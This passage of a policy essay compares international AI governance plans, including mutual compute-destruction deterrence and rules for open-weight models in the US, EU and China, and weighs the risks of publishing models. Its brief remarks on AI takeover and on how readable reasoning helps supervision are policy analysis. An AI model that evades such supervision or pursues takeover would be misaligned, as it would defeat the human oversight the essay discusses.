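Forethought is more worried about what happens if the deal collapses. Plan A pauses most software progress from about 2030, but the stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

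This would tempt each side to act first if it feared that the other was about to. In response, Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working.

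Forethought doubts that the threat would be credible. It would have to work within days, before the violator could finish an intelligence explosion or copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere. The other side would also have to accept losing its own data centres, since the violator would retaliate. Fear of retaliation, which prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence, might here stop a country from punishing a violation. By the late 2030s, the two sides might also have to destroy chip factories and most of their robotic industry to prevent a quick recovery.

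Forethought would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments could build more data centres later but would find it much harder to give up those they had built. Forethought admits that this has a downside for safety, because a large model that reasons in readable text is easier to supervise than a smaller, more efficient one that doesn't. Software improvements also leak more easily than chips. Whether to freeze chips first therefore depends partly on whether hidden projects or a sudden collapse of the deal would be more dangerous.

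According to Forethought, Plan A's authors made mutual destruction central to the plan because of this problem. *Executive summary* reports their view that building more data centres makes sense only if rapid growth has large benefits, verification is reliable, and the destruction would really happen. They also argue that a conflict after Plan A would be no worse than one after an uncontrolled race. Forethought disagrees, because a collapse would leave many more countries and companies with enough chips for a very fast intelligence explosion.

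Publishing frontier weights would make the threat even less useful. Destroying a data centre can set a country back only if it also removes the country's models or leaves too few chips to run them. If the model were published, the violator could recover the weights from any copy and would need only new chips. Plan A therefore has a particularly strong reason to keep weights closed, a reason that doesn't apply to agreements that rely on other penalties.

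The governments also need a way to settle less serious disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, criticises Plan A for offering little between arguing and destroying data centres. MIRI's more specific draft requires an accused state to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the council can investigate. Such a procedure could handle a vague suspicion about a hidden cluster. Complaints about a published model would be harder to resolve, because a state could truthfully say that it didn't know who was running the model on its territory.

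### Current policy in the United States, Europe and China

The White House has chosen voluntary tests for new models and, according to reports in August 2026, exempted published models from them. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so testing before release is more valuable for a published model than for a closed one. One defence of the exemption is that outsiders can test published models themselves, but they can do so only after release.

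Under the EU's AI Act, which is binding, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare some of the technical documents that other developers owe to regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must notify the European Commission, test the models (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

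Mistral Large 4 may be one of these models. If the 4,000 chips that trained it for two months were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they did about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Chips twice as fast would have put the model well over the threshold. Even if the model is below it, Mistral might not qualify for the open-source exemption, because anyone who hosts the model needs a separate licence.

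Some of these duties lose much of their effect after publication. Protecting weights against theft no longer matters once anyone can download them, and a developer may never hear of an incident on a stranger's computer. The Act allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for a published model that power is useful mainly before the developer uploads the weights. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before publication, so a developer that misjudged the risk could publish it before the Commission had a chance to object.

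China encourages developers to publish models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China and exempt those that only develop the technology, so a company that only uploads weights may not be covered. Publishing probably also helps Chinese companies commercially, because American export controls restrict their access to chips, and foreign users who download a model run it on their own chips. Some of these companies are still interested in stricter tests. Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues.

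The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could deal with published models before the two countries trust each other enough for treaty inspections. They could begin with a common set of tests. Either government could also use the new communication channel to warn the other if it found that a published model had a serious hacking ability. The value of a warning would depend on whether companies could fix their software before attackers used the model. A warning before publication would be much more useful, but a government would have to reveal what it knew about one of its own companies' unreleased products.

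### Should governments limit publication?

Supporters of publication argue that it spreads economic benefits and power. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says published models support research, reduce market concentration and let many people look for flaws. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also says they help prevent concentration of power. Preventing that concentration seems the strongest argument for publishing. If a few companies and governments controlled all advanced AI, they could decide who may use it, raise prices or cut off a foreign hospital, and users would have no alternative.

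Power from AI depends on chips as well as model weights. Running many copies of a model takes many chips, and a few companies own most of them. Those companies can also use any model that others publish. A published model can give a hospital independence from its supplier, but it does much less to help a small country compete with a large one.

Critics say that governments should at least test a model before its developer publishes it, because publication can't be undone. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants mandatory tests for both published and closed models. Most models would presumably pass and could still be published. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that would burden competitors who publish theirs. This interest is a reason to have independent testers, but it doesn't invalidate the argument for testing.

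Supporters of publishing models reply that closed models are dangerous too, because thieves can steal their weights, users can get around their safeguards, and outsiders can't easily check the developer's claims. That is a reason to test both kinds of model, not to exempt either. Supporters also say that an American rule wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally capable model. This is a better objection, but only when an equally dangerous model is already available or about to be.

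Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more neutral. It argues that publishing ever more powerful models probably can't continue in the long run, but favors waiting until this is clear over spending political capital on an immediate ban. It also argues that if companies learn to control their closed systems, published models would pose only a limited threat of AI takeover, because the best closed models are about six months ahead. This argument is reasonable for takeover, since stronger systems might contain weaker ones, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, since a more advanced model may not help people who are already infected.

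Özcan and colleagues object to treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established the conditions for safe publication. They propose opening models in stages, which would avoid a permanent choice between open and closed models.

Another proposal would reward developers with antitrust protection if they test a model before releasing it. Competitors that agree to hold back their products normally risk a lawsuit, even if they do it for safety. With protection, they could agree on common tests and wait for the results without fearing that one of them would release early. The protection would have to be narrow, or the largest companies could use safety as an excuse to exclude smaller ones. It would also do little to influence foreign developers with no reason to fear American antitrust law.

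### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Some dangerous abilities will probably spread whatever governments decide about publication. Someone may steal a closed model, train a similar one on hidden chips, or publish one in a country with weaker rules. Investment in defences helps in all of these cases, and it doesn't require verifiers to find out who has a copy. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the benefits of published models depend on such investment, and calls for greater resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, public information and institutions.

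In cybersecurity, the months before published models catch up with closed ones are useful only if organizations install the patches that software companies write. Large cloud companies can update their machines quickly, but a hospital or water company may still have old equipment when the published model appears. A government could therefore pay to replace such equipment long before it knew which model would threaten it.

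Biological defence takes longer, and a single failure could be disastrous. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can improve disease surveillance and protective equipment. None of these measures requires knowing which model an attacker used.

Scher and colleagues accept that defences are worth building but don't think they can replace a halt. Plan A similarly recommends substantial defences against biological weapons but strongly favours preventing them.

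Governments can no longer prevent access to models that developers have already published, so they have to rely on defences and on the limited number of people able and willing to misuse them. While a model remains closed, they can still compare how long their defences will take with how long they can delay publication. A government might reasonably allow a model with strong hacking skills to be published after a few months of repairs to vulnerable software, but refuse to allow one that could help design a biological virus for which no defence was likely for years.
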